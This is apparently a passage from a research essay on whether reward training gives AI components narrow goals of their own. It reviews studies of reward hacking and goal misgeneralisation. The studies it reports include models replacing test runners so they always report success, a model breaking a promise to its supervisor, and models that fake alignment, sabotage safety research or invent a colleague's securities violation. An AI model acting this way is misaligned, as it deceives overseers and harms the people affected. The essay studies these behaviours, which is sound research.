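A model rewarded for passing tests may have a habit, so that familiar kinds of tests trigger a familiar trick, such as returning the expected answers without computing them. It may have the goal of obtaining reward, and pass tests because it believes that the grader (the program that scores its output) rewards this. It may have the goal of producing what was rewarded, and try to make tests pass whether or not anyone is scoring. Or it may have the intended goal of writing software that works, but wrongly treat a passed test as proof that the software does.

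The four explanations fit the same behaviour in training but predict different things afterwards.

| What training left | Component learns that nobody is scoring it | Developers retrain it on corrected tests | Developers move it to another product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Carries on | Trick fades in the retrained situations and may linger elsewhere | Trick appears where the situation looks familiar |
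| Goal of obtaining reward | Loses its reason to pass tests | Conduct changes quickly, but the goal stays | Looks for whatever earns reward there |
| Goal of passing tests | Carries on, by new means if necessary | Conduct improves where cheating fails, but the goal may survive | Seeks tests to pass, even if they no longer matter |
| Intended goal with a blind spot | Carries on, with the same omissions | Omissions shrink as the tests expose them | Same omissions, until someone points them out |

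The second column depends on what the component knows, since the end of the reward can't affect a component that doesn't hear about it.

A habit that passes tests and a goal of passing them both persist after scoring stops, but an experimenter can tell them apart by blocking the component's usual trick. A component with the goal should look for another way to make the tests pass, while one with the habit should repeat the trick or give up. Only the goal of passing tests closely resembles identification with a subgoal. A component whose goal is reward is more like Kerr's soldiers in Vietnam, who did whatever would get them home.

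### When the reward model mistakes a means for an end

Developers often can't write down a formula for what they want, so they show people pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the answers. The model's scores then serve as the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains how this can lead the reward model to score a step towards a goal as an end in itself.

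If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. The usual training method doesn't allow for the second possibility. It assumes that people compare the rewards contained in the behaviour they see, when they may be judging where the behaviour leads. The reward model therefore confuses a situation's reward with its value, which is the reward one can expect from that situation onwards. Marklund and colleagues define the confusion as

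c × learned reward + k = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The constants *c* and *k* only change the scale, and *c* is positive. The degree of confusion, β, is above 0 and at most 1. It provably reaches 1 if people compare single steps from the same starting point and judge each step by the value of where it ends. With longer clips of behaviour, the learned reward is a mixture.

A version of their example with three situations shows why a slight confusion can matter. An agent spends most of its time in an ordinary situation with a reward of 0. From there it can reach an intermediate step, with a reward of −1, and then the goal, with a reward of 20. It then returns to the ordinary situation and needs 100 moves on average to reach the intermediate step again, so a full cycle takes about 102 moves. Suppose the reward model is right about everything except the intermediate step, which it scores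 as +1 because that step leads to the goal.

| What the agent does | True reward per move | Learned reward per move |
|---|---|---|
| Goes on to the goal every time | (20 − 1) / 102 = 0.19 | (20 + 1) / 102 = 0.21 |
| Stays at the intermediate step | −1 | +1 |

Training on the learned reward favours staying at the step, even though this has the worst true result available. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, leads to this outcome if the goal's reward is large enough and the agent can reach the goal only rarely. The proof covers only this small example, and they think real reward models are unlikely to fit their definition exactly. But they expect similar problems wherever an agent can seldom return to the goal and can easily stay at a promising step.

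In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, for example, an agent learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward model. To finish the level, it had to use a ladder to get a key, and finishing the level ended the game. The reward model rewarded the agent for being at the top of the ladder, so it climbed up and stayed there. Hand-written rewards can have the same fault. Another agent, rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its destination, learned to circle the destination without arriving.

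The error in the ladder case was in the reward model, although Merton's phrase about an instrumental value becoming a terminal one describes the behavior well. The policy, which chooses the actions, followed the reward it was given. Similarly, a buyer whose bonus formula pays for each round of negotiation may never sign a contract, and the formula is at fault. The ladder case is good evidence that rewards can diverge from what people want, but it doesn't establish a lasting goal because it doesn't show whether the agent would have come down if someone had corrected the reward model.

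### Whether reward becomes the goal

One objection to the third premise concerns the role of reward in training. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the algorithm changes the weights by

change = step size × reward × (direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

Reward appears here only as a multiplier on how strongly training reinforces what the model just did. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) therefore argues that such training will not generally produce agents that primarily value reward. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens whatever computation the robot's network was running at the time, which was probably about rubbish and bins. Learning later that the button changes its weights would give the robot no reason to seize it, because nothing in its training has reinforced an interest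 in the button.

The fact that training selects for high reward doesn't by itself show that it produces what Turner calls a "reward optimizer", a system that would reliably choose reward over completing the task if it could have only one. Suppose the robot gets reward only when the bin is full, and the bin is the only red object in the room. Training then selects just as strongly for approaching red things as for filling bins.

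Turner's objection does little to support the psychological view. It makes a goal of obtaining reward less likely, but still leaves the robot with an interest in filling bins. An agent that values filling bins for its own sake is more like the devoted official than an agent that works for reward is.

One reply to Turner is that his argument is about algorithms that adjust a policy directly, while some other algorithms explicitly search for actions with a high predicted reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Another reply is that language models, unlike the robot, have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. They can produce a thought such as "the grader will probably check this" early on, and if a high score follows, training reinforces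 it. Turner has since accepted this point.

Variety in training may matter too. A comment on *Physics of RL*, a post about toy models of this process, suggests that training across many different environments favours patterns of thought that are useful in all of them, such as reward-seeking. A model trained on coding, chess and customer complaints can use "find out what scores well" in all three, but "make the tests pass" only in coding. A component with one narrow job and one local reward benefits less from the general strategy. If this is right, narrow training should tend to leave habits or a goal tied to the task, and broad training should be more likely to leave reward-seeking.

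Good behaviour in training doesn't show which of these has happened. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motivation that would do equally well in training. An AI might seek reward or something close to it, scheme by behaving well to gain influence it wants for another purpose, or have a mix of other motives that together produce the same behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that these motivations can lead to very different results after deployment.

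### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A researcher can separate these motives by changing what the model believes will earn reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using saved versions of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles and memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

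Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader both times, even when that meant being honest against the leadership's supposed wishes. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership or European law. When two of those other authorities conflicted in the documents, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training.

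To check the method, they trained three other models to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, but in three of four tests it did not show the model trained to please users favoring them over the grader. The method measures reward-seeking only in the kinds of task it uses, and it can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else.

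Even so, this is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something that plays the same causal role as a career incentive. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour when it learned that the criteria had changed, as an ambitious official would. A fixed habit or a devotion to finishing tasks would not predict a drop from 87% to 9%. The result also suggests that such a component would be easy to redirect with a corrected reward, provided it was informed of the correction. Its good behaviour would then depend on its belief that a grader was present and would reward that behaviour.

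### How far learned cheating spreads

An internalised goal should also influence behaviour outside the tasks on which the component earned its reward. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of this, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told language models about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through prompts or invented documents, then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its real products. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted.

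The models that learned to hack also behaved badly in settings unrelated to coding tests. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), they pretended to accept their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave worse in general.

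The spread has been uneven in other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models and tasks. Most of their models learned to hack, but their average rates of misaligned behaviour across six tests were low. In the four runs that learned to hack after reading about it in invented documents, the averages ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%.

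Most of this came from one scenario. The model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager turns out to have broken the securities rules. It then has a chance to invent a violation. The worst model did so 65% of the time, which accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points in its average.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found almost no spread. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of coding tasks, and the models learned to cheat without being told how. GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. But on the six tests from Anthropic's study, the trained models scored about zero, except on one test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before the training.

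Yudelson and Ivanov also observed the models in unfamiliar environments. A model with a general drive for reward should look for weaknesses wherever it could raise a score, but these models often tried the first trick they came up with and then stopped. In a maze task, they could have searched the files for the reward function. They seldom did, though they exploited it the few times they found it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that training taught the models a set of tricks and some inclination to use them.

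This seems to conflict with the results of Højmark and colleagues, who tested hacking versions of the same two models. On short Python tasks, the hacking version of GPT-OSS shifted its coding style towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi, the shift was 15 points in the hacking version and 2 in the original. The findings may be compatible, because a model can pursue a score it has been told about without doing much to find out how an unfamiliar one works. The tasks that showed the large shift were also similar to the hacking models' training. GPT-OSS may therefore have acquired a tendency to pursue reward that is strong in coding and weak elsewhere.

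None of these results looks much like identification with a department. A loyal member of a testing department would put passing tests ahead of everything else. A model that frames a colleague isn't trying to pass tests, so the generalization in Anthropic's study was more like a change of character.

### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues found several ways to prevent the spread of misalignment, including more varied safety training. The most reliable, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that the hack was acceptable. The model still learned to hack but didn't become misaligned in other ways.

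Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would usually fail. When the prompt didn't permit hacking, the models that learned to hack got misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. In other runs with the same tests, the prompt included sentences such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." Those models also hacked, but their scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

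Training rewarded the same cheating in both cases, so the description must have changed what the model learned. Someone who secretly breaks a rule may come to see herself as a rule-breaker and behave accordingly, but someone who had permission has little reason to. Similarly, unauthorised cheating may be typical of a dishonest character, so reinforcing it makes that whole character more likely. An obedient assistant would also cheat when authorised, so training can reinforce authorised cheating without changing the character.

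Jose and Stastny tested whether changing a model's view of its own conduct before reinforcement learning would work as well as a prompt, as it should if that view is what matters. They first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. The model adopted this opinion, defended it in debate and judged its own hacks more favourably. But after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models without this preparation. Its stated opinion of hacking evidently had little effect on what it learned during reinforcement learning.

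The documents could still influence the spread when they created a new association. In another experiment, the documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to hack, a model trained on these documents appealed to consequences more often when answering ethical questions, but a model that learned to hack without them didn't. Jose and Stastny suggest that the approving documents failed because they had to override a link between cheating and bad character the model had already learned from its original training text. Their documents amounted to about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), a tiny amount compared with that text.

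These associations play part of the role that self-understanding plays in people, since they affect what a rewarded act leads to elsewhere. But the prompt's effect has a simpler explanation. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation as tying the unwanted behaviour to a cue that is absent in normal use. On this account, the model has learned to produce the behaviour when the prompt permits it, and the cue may still bring out the bad character.

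An experimenter could compare the two accounts by adding the permission text to the trading scenario. If the text acts as a cue, the inoculated model should start framing its colleague. If permission kept the bad character from forming, the model should frame its colleague no more often than an untrained model given the same text.

The effect of framing isn't universal either. In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, prompting the model to hack produced the highest average misalignment, although they agree that the results are too noisy to support much. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse of inoculation. Partway through training, they added prompts describing reward hacking as a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model, while still rewarding it. The hacking dropped only briefly, but broader misalignment didn't follow, and the models' reasoning contained no mention of the warning. A person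 who kept doing something after hearing it condemned in those terms would probably have to think about what her behavior implied about her.

### After the developers correct the reward

Researchers ran the evaluations in these studies after reinforcement learning, when no reward was changing the weights. Whatever produces the cheating therefore outlasts the reward that created it, so a component doesn't necessarily stop pursuing its local target as soon as the reward ends. This doesn't show that the component has a goal, because a habit would persist too.

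Correcting the reward is a harder test of whether a goal lasts, and the evidence on it is indirect. Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader but did not change the reward. They warn that retraining may only teach a reward-seeking model what the grader rewards in particular settings, improving its conduct without changing its motive. They cite as partial support earlier work by Schoen and colleagues, in which training against misbehaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. However, one of Golechha and colleagues' models learned to hack and then lost the behaviour while the flawed tests still rewarded it, so a rewarded behaviour doesn't always last even when the reward is left uncorrected.

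None of these studies retrained a reward-hacking model on a corrected reward and then checked whether it would cheat in other ways. They also all trained a whole language model on tasks it carried out by itself, so they did not directly test the third premise for components of a larger system, which is the case that matters for the comparison with departments.

Such an experiment could start by training the coding component on flawed tests inside a working product. Developers would then repair the tests and continue training until the cheating stopped. Next, they would move the component to a second product whose tests had a different weakness, tell it what the users needed, and compare it with a component trained on sound tests from the beginning. If the retrained component cheated more, and found a new way to do it, the old reward would have left more than a habit. Developers could also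 distinguish a goal of passing tests from a goal of obtaining reward by telling some copies that the reward now depended only on what users reported, not on the tests.

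## What training one network on a single global loss rules out

If local rewards can leave narrow targets in a component, developers could try to avoid local rewards by building the system as one network and training it end to end on a single global loss. Training this way is the strongest reason to expect that AI components won't drift, and it applies whether or not they lack loyalty or ambition.

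### The gradient argument

Let L be the global loss and θ_k the weights of component *k*. Each training step changes those weights by

Δθ_k = −η ∂L/∂θ_k

where η is the step size and ∂L/∂θ_k, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss rises with each weight. L is the same for every component.

Suppose the transcriber and the translator are two parts of one network, and a weight in the transcriber controls how readily it drops short words. Raising this weight slightly would remove some "um"s and lower the count of wrong words by 0.02, but it would also remove a few "not"s and raise the translation loss by 0.05. End-to-end training would lower the weight because it uses only the translation loss, even though training the transcriber to reduce the count of wrong words would raise it.

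*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the training signal that an early part of a language model receives in end-to-end and local training. In end-to-end training, the error in the final prediction passes back through all the later parts, so the early part's update depends on how they used its output. In local training, the early part makes its own prediction, and its update depends only on the error in that prediction. For small changes, the end-to-end gradient gives each part the same guidance as a difference reward, but doesn't require choosing a default output.

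Training may settle at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero for every component. A small change of size ε to one component's weights then changes the training loss only by order ε². If the point is also a local minimum, no small change lowers the training loss, whether it affects one component or several. So no component there can be serving a private target in a way that raises the training loss if a small adjustment would remove that increase.

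This guarantee is useful, but it covers only small changes and only the training examples. The network might still do better if two components changed a lot at the same time. The gradient is also zero for any behaviour that never affects the training loss, so training doesn't correct what a component would do in situations that don't come up during training. Developers also often stop training before it reaches a stationary point.

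### Early layers that discard what later layers need

Researchers can measure how much the global gradient matters by removing it. In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) split an image-recognition network into modules. They trained each module, with its own small classifier, to name the object in the picture, and passed no gradient between modules. The table shows the percentage of test pictures that the whole network misclassified. The last column gives the results for an improved local loss.

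| Modules | Each trained to name the object | Each also trained to preserve information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (end to end) | 7.37% | – |
| 2 | 10.30% | 7.76% |
| 4 | 16.07% | 8.58% |
| 8 | 21.19% | 11.13% |
| 16 | 24.59% | 12.75% |

Each module's local task was the same as the whole network's global task. The early modules were better at it than the corresponding layers of the end-to-end network, but the later modules barely improved on the early ones.

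To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained new networks to name the object, or to reconstruct the picture, from each layer's output. In the end-to-end network, every layer kept the information needed to name the object, while other details gradually disappeared. In the locally trained network, the early modules lost both kinds of information. A small module can't use every clue in a picture, and its own loss doesn't reward keeping clues that only a later module could use. The factory engineer who reports that an alloy is "not suitable" but leaves out the test results does something similar.

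The improved loss also rewards a module when a decoder can reconstruct the picture from its output. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger set of pictures, a network split into two modules made slightly fewer errors than the same network trained end to end (21.85% against 22.03%). Local training can therefore preserve what later modules need, but somebody has to work out what that is and put it into the local loss.

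Language models show a milder version of the same problem. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) split models of 125 million and 400 million parameters into blocks and trained each block to predict the next token. With the simplest design, the loss was about 1.7% higher than in end-to-end training when models were split into two blocks, and nearly 5% higher with four. The first block alone did almost as well as the full stack. Moon and colleagues call this "representation myopia", though they note that it doesn't prove the blocks discarded any particular information.

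Two other training objectives were meant to make the blocks look further ahead. Training the first block to predict two tokens instead of one helped, but doing the same with deeper blocks made the model worse. The second objective was meant to make a block's output informative about later text. A block could satisfy it by encoding which document the text came from and its position in that document, and the gap to end-to-end training was more than five times as large with this objective as without it. Each design was trained only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

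Yin and colleagues got closer to end-to-end results with models of up to 2 billion parameters. Each module made its predictions through a copy of the final module's output layer, which only the final loss could change. No gradient passed between modules, but the copy carried some information back from the end of the network. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The largest model scored 21.57 with two modules and 22.21 with four, against 20.93 for end-to-end training. In a smaller model split into two modules, sharing the output layer closed about 40% of the gap with end-to-end training that separate output layers had left.

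So local training does worse because each module receives too little information about the others, and the global gradient is only one way to supply it. These experiments show that a local reward can damage the whole system even when it measures the right thing. They provide no evidence that the modules acquired goals, since training on a local loss is enough to explain why a module discards useful information.

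### The balancing target in mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models have a local training target even though developers train them end to end. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If the model is trained only on the language loss, the router may keep choosing the same few experts. The others then get too little training to become useful, which makes the router even less likely to choose them. Experts also run on different chips, so an overloaded expert delays the rest.

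Developers have usually dealt with this by adding a second loss:

balance loss = α × Σ f_i P_i

Here P_i is the average score the router gives expert *i*, f_i is the expert's share of the tokens, scaled so that an even share counts as 1, and the constant α sets the weight of the balance loss relative to the language loss. Suppose a layer has two experts and the router sends each token to one of them. If one expert gets 90% of the tokens with an average score of 0.9, the sum is 1.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.64. If each expert gets half the tokens with an average score of 0.5, the sum is 1. The balance loss falls as the load evens out, even if the busy expert was the better choice for 90% of the tokens.

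Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) at DeepSeek called the effect of this term on the weights "interference gradients". Their paper, *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed balancing the experts without an auxiliary loss. When the router picks experts, the method adds a small bonus to each expert's score. After each batch, it raises the bonus of underused experts and lowers that of overused ones. The bonus affects which experts get each token but contributes nothing to the gradient.

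With the new method, perplexity fell from 9.56 to 9.50 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the 3-billion-parameter model. The balance improved much more. In the smaller model, the busiest expert went from handling 72% more tokens than an even share to handling only 4% more. At its usual strength, the local target had therefore raised the models' perplexity by well under 1%.

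DeepSeek never removed the balance loss completely. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3 kept a very weak version to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same combination in the newer model. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that the bonus method alone gives worse models than the balance loss, and that the two work best together. This conflicts with the 2024 results, possibly because the models differed in size or design.

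Other developers have kept the balance loss but made it less strict. If the loss applies to each small batch, a batch of French text has to go to all the experts equally, so none can specialise in French. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) describes how Qwen3 avoids this by balancing over a much larger batch.

Unlike a department's target, the balance loss also serves the whole system. It keeps computing costs down, which the language loss doesn't measure, and it prevents a collapse that would hurt the language loss in the long run. Because of it, many current models are only approximately "trained on a single global loss."

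### Sub-policies that disappear

Training on the global reward alone can also make the separate components disappear. In reinforcement learning, an option consists of a sub-policy, such as "go to the north door", and a rule for when to return control. Bacon, Harb and Precup (*The Option-Critic Architecture*, 2016) trained options end to end from the reward for the whole task. Their agent learned to cross a grid of four rooms, and its options tended to end near doorways, which looked like sensible subgoals.

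*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that options trained only for reward tend to disappear, because an agent can solve any task by choosing single actions. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) lists other forms of collapse, in which one option does the whole task or several become nearly identical.

To keep the options distinct, researchers added other objectives. One was a "deliberation cost", based on Simon's bounded rationality, which required a new option to beat the current one by some margin before replacing it. *The Termination Critic* (2019) gave the hand-back rule its own objective, and *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* added a reward for options that differed from one another.

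Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, show why the original hand-back rule collapses. It learns from

advantage = value of the current option − value of the best option

This advantage can never be above zero. If the current option is worth 9 and the best is worth 10, the advantage is −1 and training makes the agent more likely to hand back control. If the current option is the best, the advantage is 0 and training doesn't make the agent less likely to do so. When Liu and Jing forced the agent to hand back control after every step, it did about as well as with the learned rule. With eight options, it took 122.5 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 117.4 for the learned rule.

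A global reward therefore does nothing to preserve a division of labour that has stopped being useful, whereas Selznick's specialists had an interest in keeping their own units going. But Liu and Jing also found that, in a typical option, about 60% of locations had become stuck on an action that no optimal policy would take, even though the agent's only reward came from the whole task. One would not expect this failure from the gradient argument.

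The original settings multiplied each early signal by 250, so a tiny apparent advantage was enough to give one action a probability above 99.9%. The agent then rarely tried anything else, and the updates shrank almost to nothing. Adding options made it less likely that all of them would be stuck in the same place, but didn't repair the existing ones. When Liu and Jing made an agent with one option take random actions 10% of the time during the second half of training, the average number of steps fell from 306.7 to 55.4. These settings are extreme, but they show that a bad habit can survive under a global reward if the agent stops trying alternatives.

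### A correct reward that teaches a proxy goal

A network can also earn a high reward in training but learn the wrong goal. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved it in testing, the agent often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

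Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays competent but pursues a proxy goal. The reward was correct and covered the whole task, and no component had a reward of its own. But the coin was always at the end during training, so running to the end and going for the coin led to the same reward, and the gradient did not correct the proxy goal.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent wasn't completely indifferent to the coin, since it missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it would have. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, though the first agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent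 to find them anywhere.

### Why a rare mistake can survive training

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when a proxy goal can survive training on a correct reward. In their running example, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". They call a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there can reduce the mouse's reward.

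Suppose that 1 training level in 1,000 is distinguishing, and that going to the corner in such a level costs 1 point, the most a mouse can score. A mouse that always goes to the corner then falls short of the best possible average by

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001

Real training never finds exactly the best policy. If it stops anywhere within 0.001 of the best average, it may produce a mouse that always goes to the corner. If 90% of levels after training have the cheese elsewhere, the same mouse falls 0.9 short of the best average.

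Their first theorem generalises this. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin of error in training, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy perfectly after training and does badly on the true goal. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce this policy, because another policy within the same margin goes to the cheese. The result depends on factors the theorem leaves out, such as which behaviour the network learns more easily.

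The remedy is to train the agent on the levels where its regret is highest, instead of averaging over a fixed set. Regret is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent gets. An adversary, usually another program, picks the levels. For the mouse that goes to the corner, it would pick only levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the average shortfall would rise from 0.001 to 1, which is large enough to affect training.

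Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their second theorem that this removes the problem in the ideal case. Some policy does as well as possible on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within 0.001 of that, the agent's regret is at most 0.001 on the worst mix of levels the adversary can find. The levels it meets after training are one possible mix, so its regret there is also at most 0.001. They assume that the agent can see what kind of level it is in and that the adversary can produce every kind of level that matters.

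They tested both approaches in three kinds of maze. In two of them, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. Training against an adversary usually required far fewer distinguishing levels. The most capable adversary, which had access to the exact best score for every level, prevented agents from pursuing the proxy in all three mazes, even when only 1 training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

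One maze comes close to Merton's description of a means becoming an end. The mouse collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for the chests. Training levels mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, ordinarily trained agents kept collecting keys they didn't need. They had no local reward for keys, yet they made much the same mistake as a purchasing department that keeps stockpiling steel after orders have fallen.

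The remedy also worked least well in this maze. In practice, the adversary has to estimate the best possible score from the highest score the agent has achieved so far. The agent rarely got high scores by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated the regret there. Training with the adversary that could edit levels then did worse than ordinary training. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee depends on knowing the best possible score.

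### Whether a component can have a goal of its own

The mouse's proxy goal belongs to the whole network, so it isn't yet a counterpart of a department with its own target. A learned optimizer comes closer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches through possible plans or outputs and picks those that do well by some objective inside the model. Training selects the model for its low loss, so the objective inside it may be one that merely accompanied low loss during training.

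A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without comparing plans, and a network can likewise learn to collect keys without searching for ways to get them. Neither would be an optimizer in this sense. Hubinger and colleagues also specify that the term refers to the whole trained network, not a separate agent formed inside it.

Their reasoning could still apply to a region of a network. Suppose the mouse's network contains a region that compares routes and picks the one that collects the most keys, while other regions steer and avoid walls. The first region would have something like a subgoal, and it would keep picking routes with the most keys in mazes it had never seen. If collecting keys had reduced reward in training, the gradient would have changed how the region scored routes or made the other regions rely on it less. In levels where every key was useful, the gradient would have made neither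 change.

Under global training, therefore, such a subgoal can diverge from the goal of the whole network only in ways that add little or nothing to the training loss, whereas a local reward can sustain a divergence that harms the whole indefinitely. A region also has no obvious way to resist correction. Merton's officials could withhold information from a superior, but the gradient acts on a region's weights directly, whatever the region computes.

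The maze experiments measured behaviour, so they don't show whether any region works this way. A researcher could look for one by training two agents from the same starting weights, one in mazes with few keys and one in mazes with plenty, then copying one region at a time from the agent that hoards keys into the other. If copying a particular region made that agent hoard keys too, and copying other regions of the same size didn't, the preference would be located in that region. Blocking the usual routes to the surplus keys would then help show whether the hoarding is a goal or a habit.

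### Where the correction stops

The global loss is usually a proxy too, although the argument so far assumes that it accurately measures what the developers want. End-to-end training optimises every component for that loss, even where it differs from what the developers want. The components of a news recommender trained to maximise views could be perfectly coordinated and still promote fake articles, because the fault would be in the loss rather than in any component.

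The remedy proposed by Abdel Sadek and colleagues has the same weakness. They assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels that separate the proxy from the true goal, but note that real rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases. An adversary that selects high-regret levels might even concentrate training on those where the reward is wrong.

Correction also ends when the developers stop updating the weights. If the coins in CoinRun move after that, the agent keeps missing them. More training with the coins in new places should fix this, but the network can't detect the problem and change course on its own, so someone first has to notice it and collect suitable levels.

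Finally, the guarantee applies only to the whole network, and developers often reuse parts of a network separately. When a transcriber is trained end to end with a translator into Chinese, the loss doesn't penalize it for failing to record whether a noun was singular or plural if the Chinese translation would be the same. If the developers then use the transcriber to write English captions, it will make singular and plural errors that didn't affect the Chinese translations.

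In a small example of this, Yin and colleagues took the output layer of a fully trained end-to-end model, froze it, and used it to train the modules of a new model locally. Perplexity was 1 to 2 points worse than with an output layer from a locally trained model, even though the end-to-end model was the better of the two. The layer had been trained together with the other layers of its original model, and part of its usefulness depended on them.

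Retraining one part separately has a more direct effect. Suppose the developers improve the captions by rewarding the transcriber for getting fewer words wrong. This is a local reward, and if they then put the transcriber back into the translation product without training the two parts together again, it may start dropping "not".

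## Groups of agents trained on one shared reward

When a transcriber and a translator are parts of one network, the gradient of the translation loss shows how each weight in the transcriber affected the translation. This doesn't work when agents exchange written messages, because a language model writes by picking one token after another. A small change to a weight usually leaves the picked tokens the same and occasionally swaps one for another, so the message doesn't change smoothly and a useful gradient can't be passed through it from the reader to the writer. Developers instead use reinforcement learning, with a reward for the whole group's result.

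Part of the end-to-end argument still applies when every agent is trained on the group's reward, because nothing in that reward favours one agent's target over the group's result. But the reward doesn't show which agent helped and which got in the way.

### Why a shared reward is a weak signal

In the usual method, a group attempts the same task several times, and the training program calculates for each attempt

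advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes every token in the first two attempts more likely and every token in the other two less likely, whichever agent produced it. If a subagent in a successful attempt reported a false lead and the main agent ignored it, training still reinforces the false lead.

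Over many attempts these errors tend to cancel out, because false leads coincide with failure more often than with success. But larger groups need more attempts. If nine agents contribute equally and independently to the variation in the reward, each accounts for a ninth of it, and the rest is noise for that agent's training. Getting as much information about an agent's conduct would then take roughly nine times as many attempts as it would if the agent worked alone.

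A difference reward would remove much of this noise but require extra computation. Few developers of language-model teams assign credit to individual messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* catalogued 84 works up to May 2026, and only one of them explicitly estimates what difference a message made.

### Agents that stop contributing

A shared reward can leave one agent doing almost nothing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found this in ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns working on maths problems. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. Both run on the same weights with different role prompts and get the same reward for the final answer.

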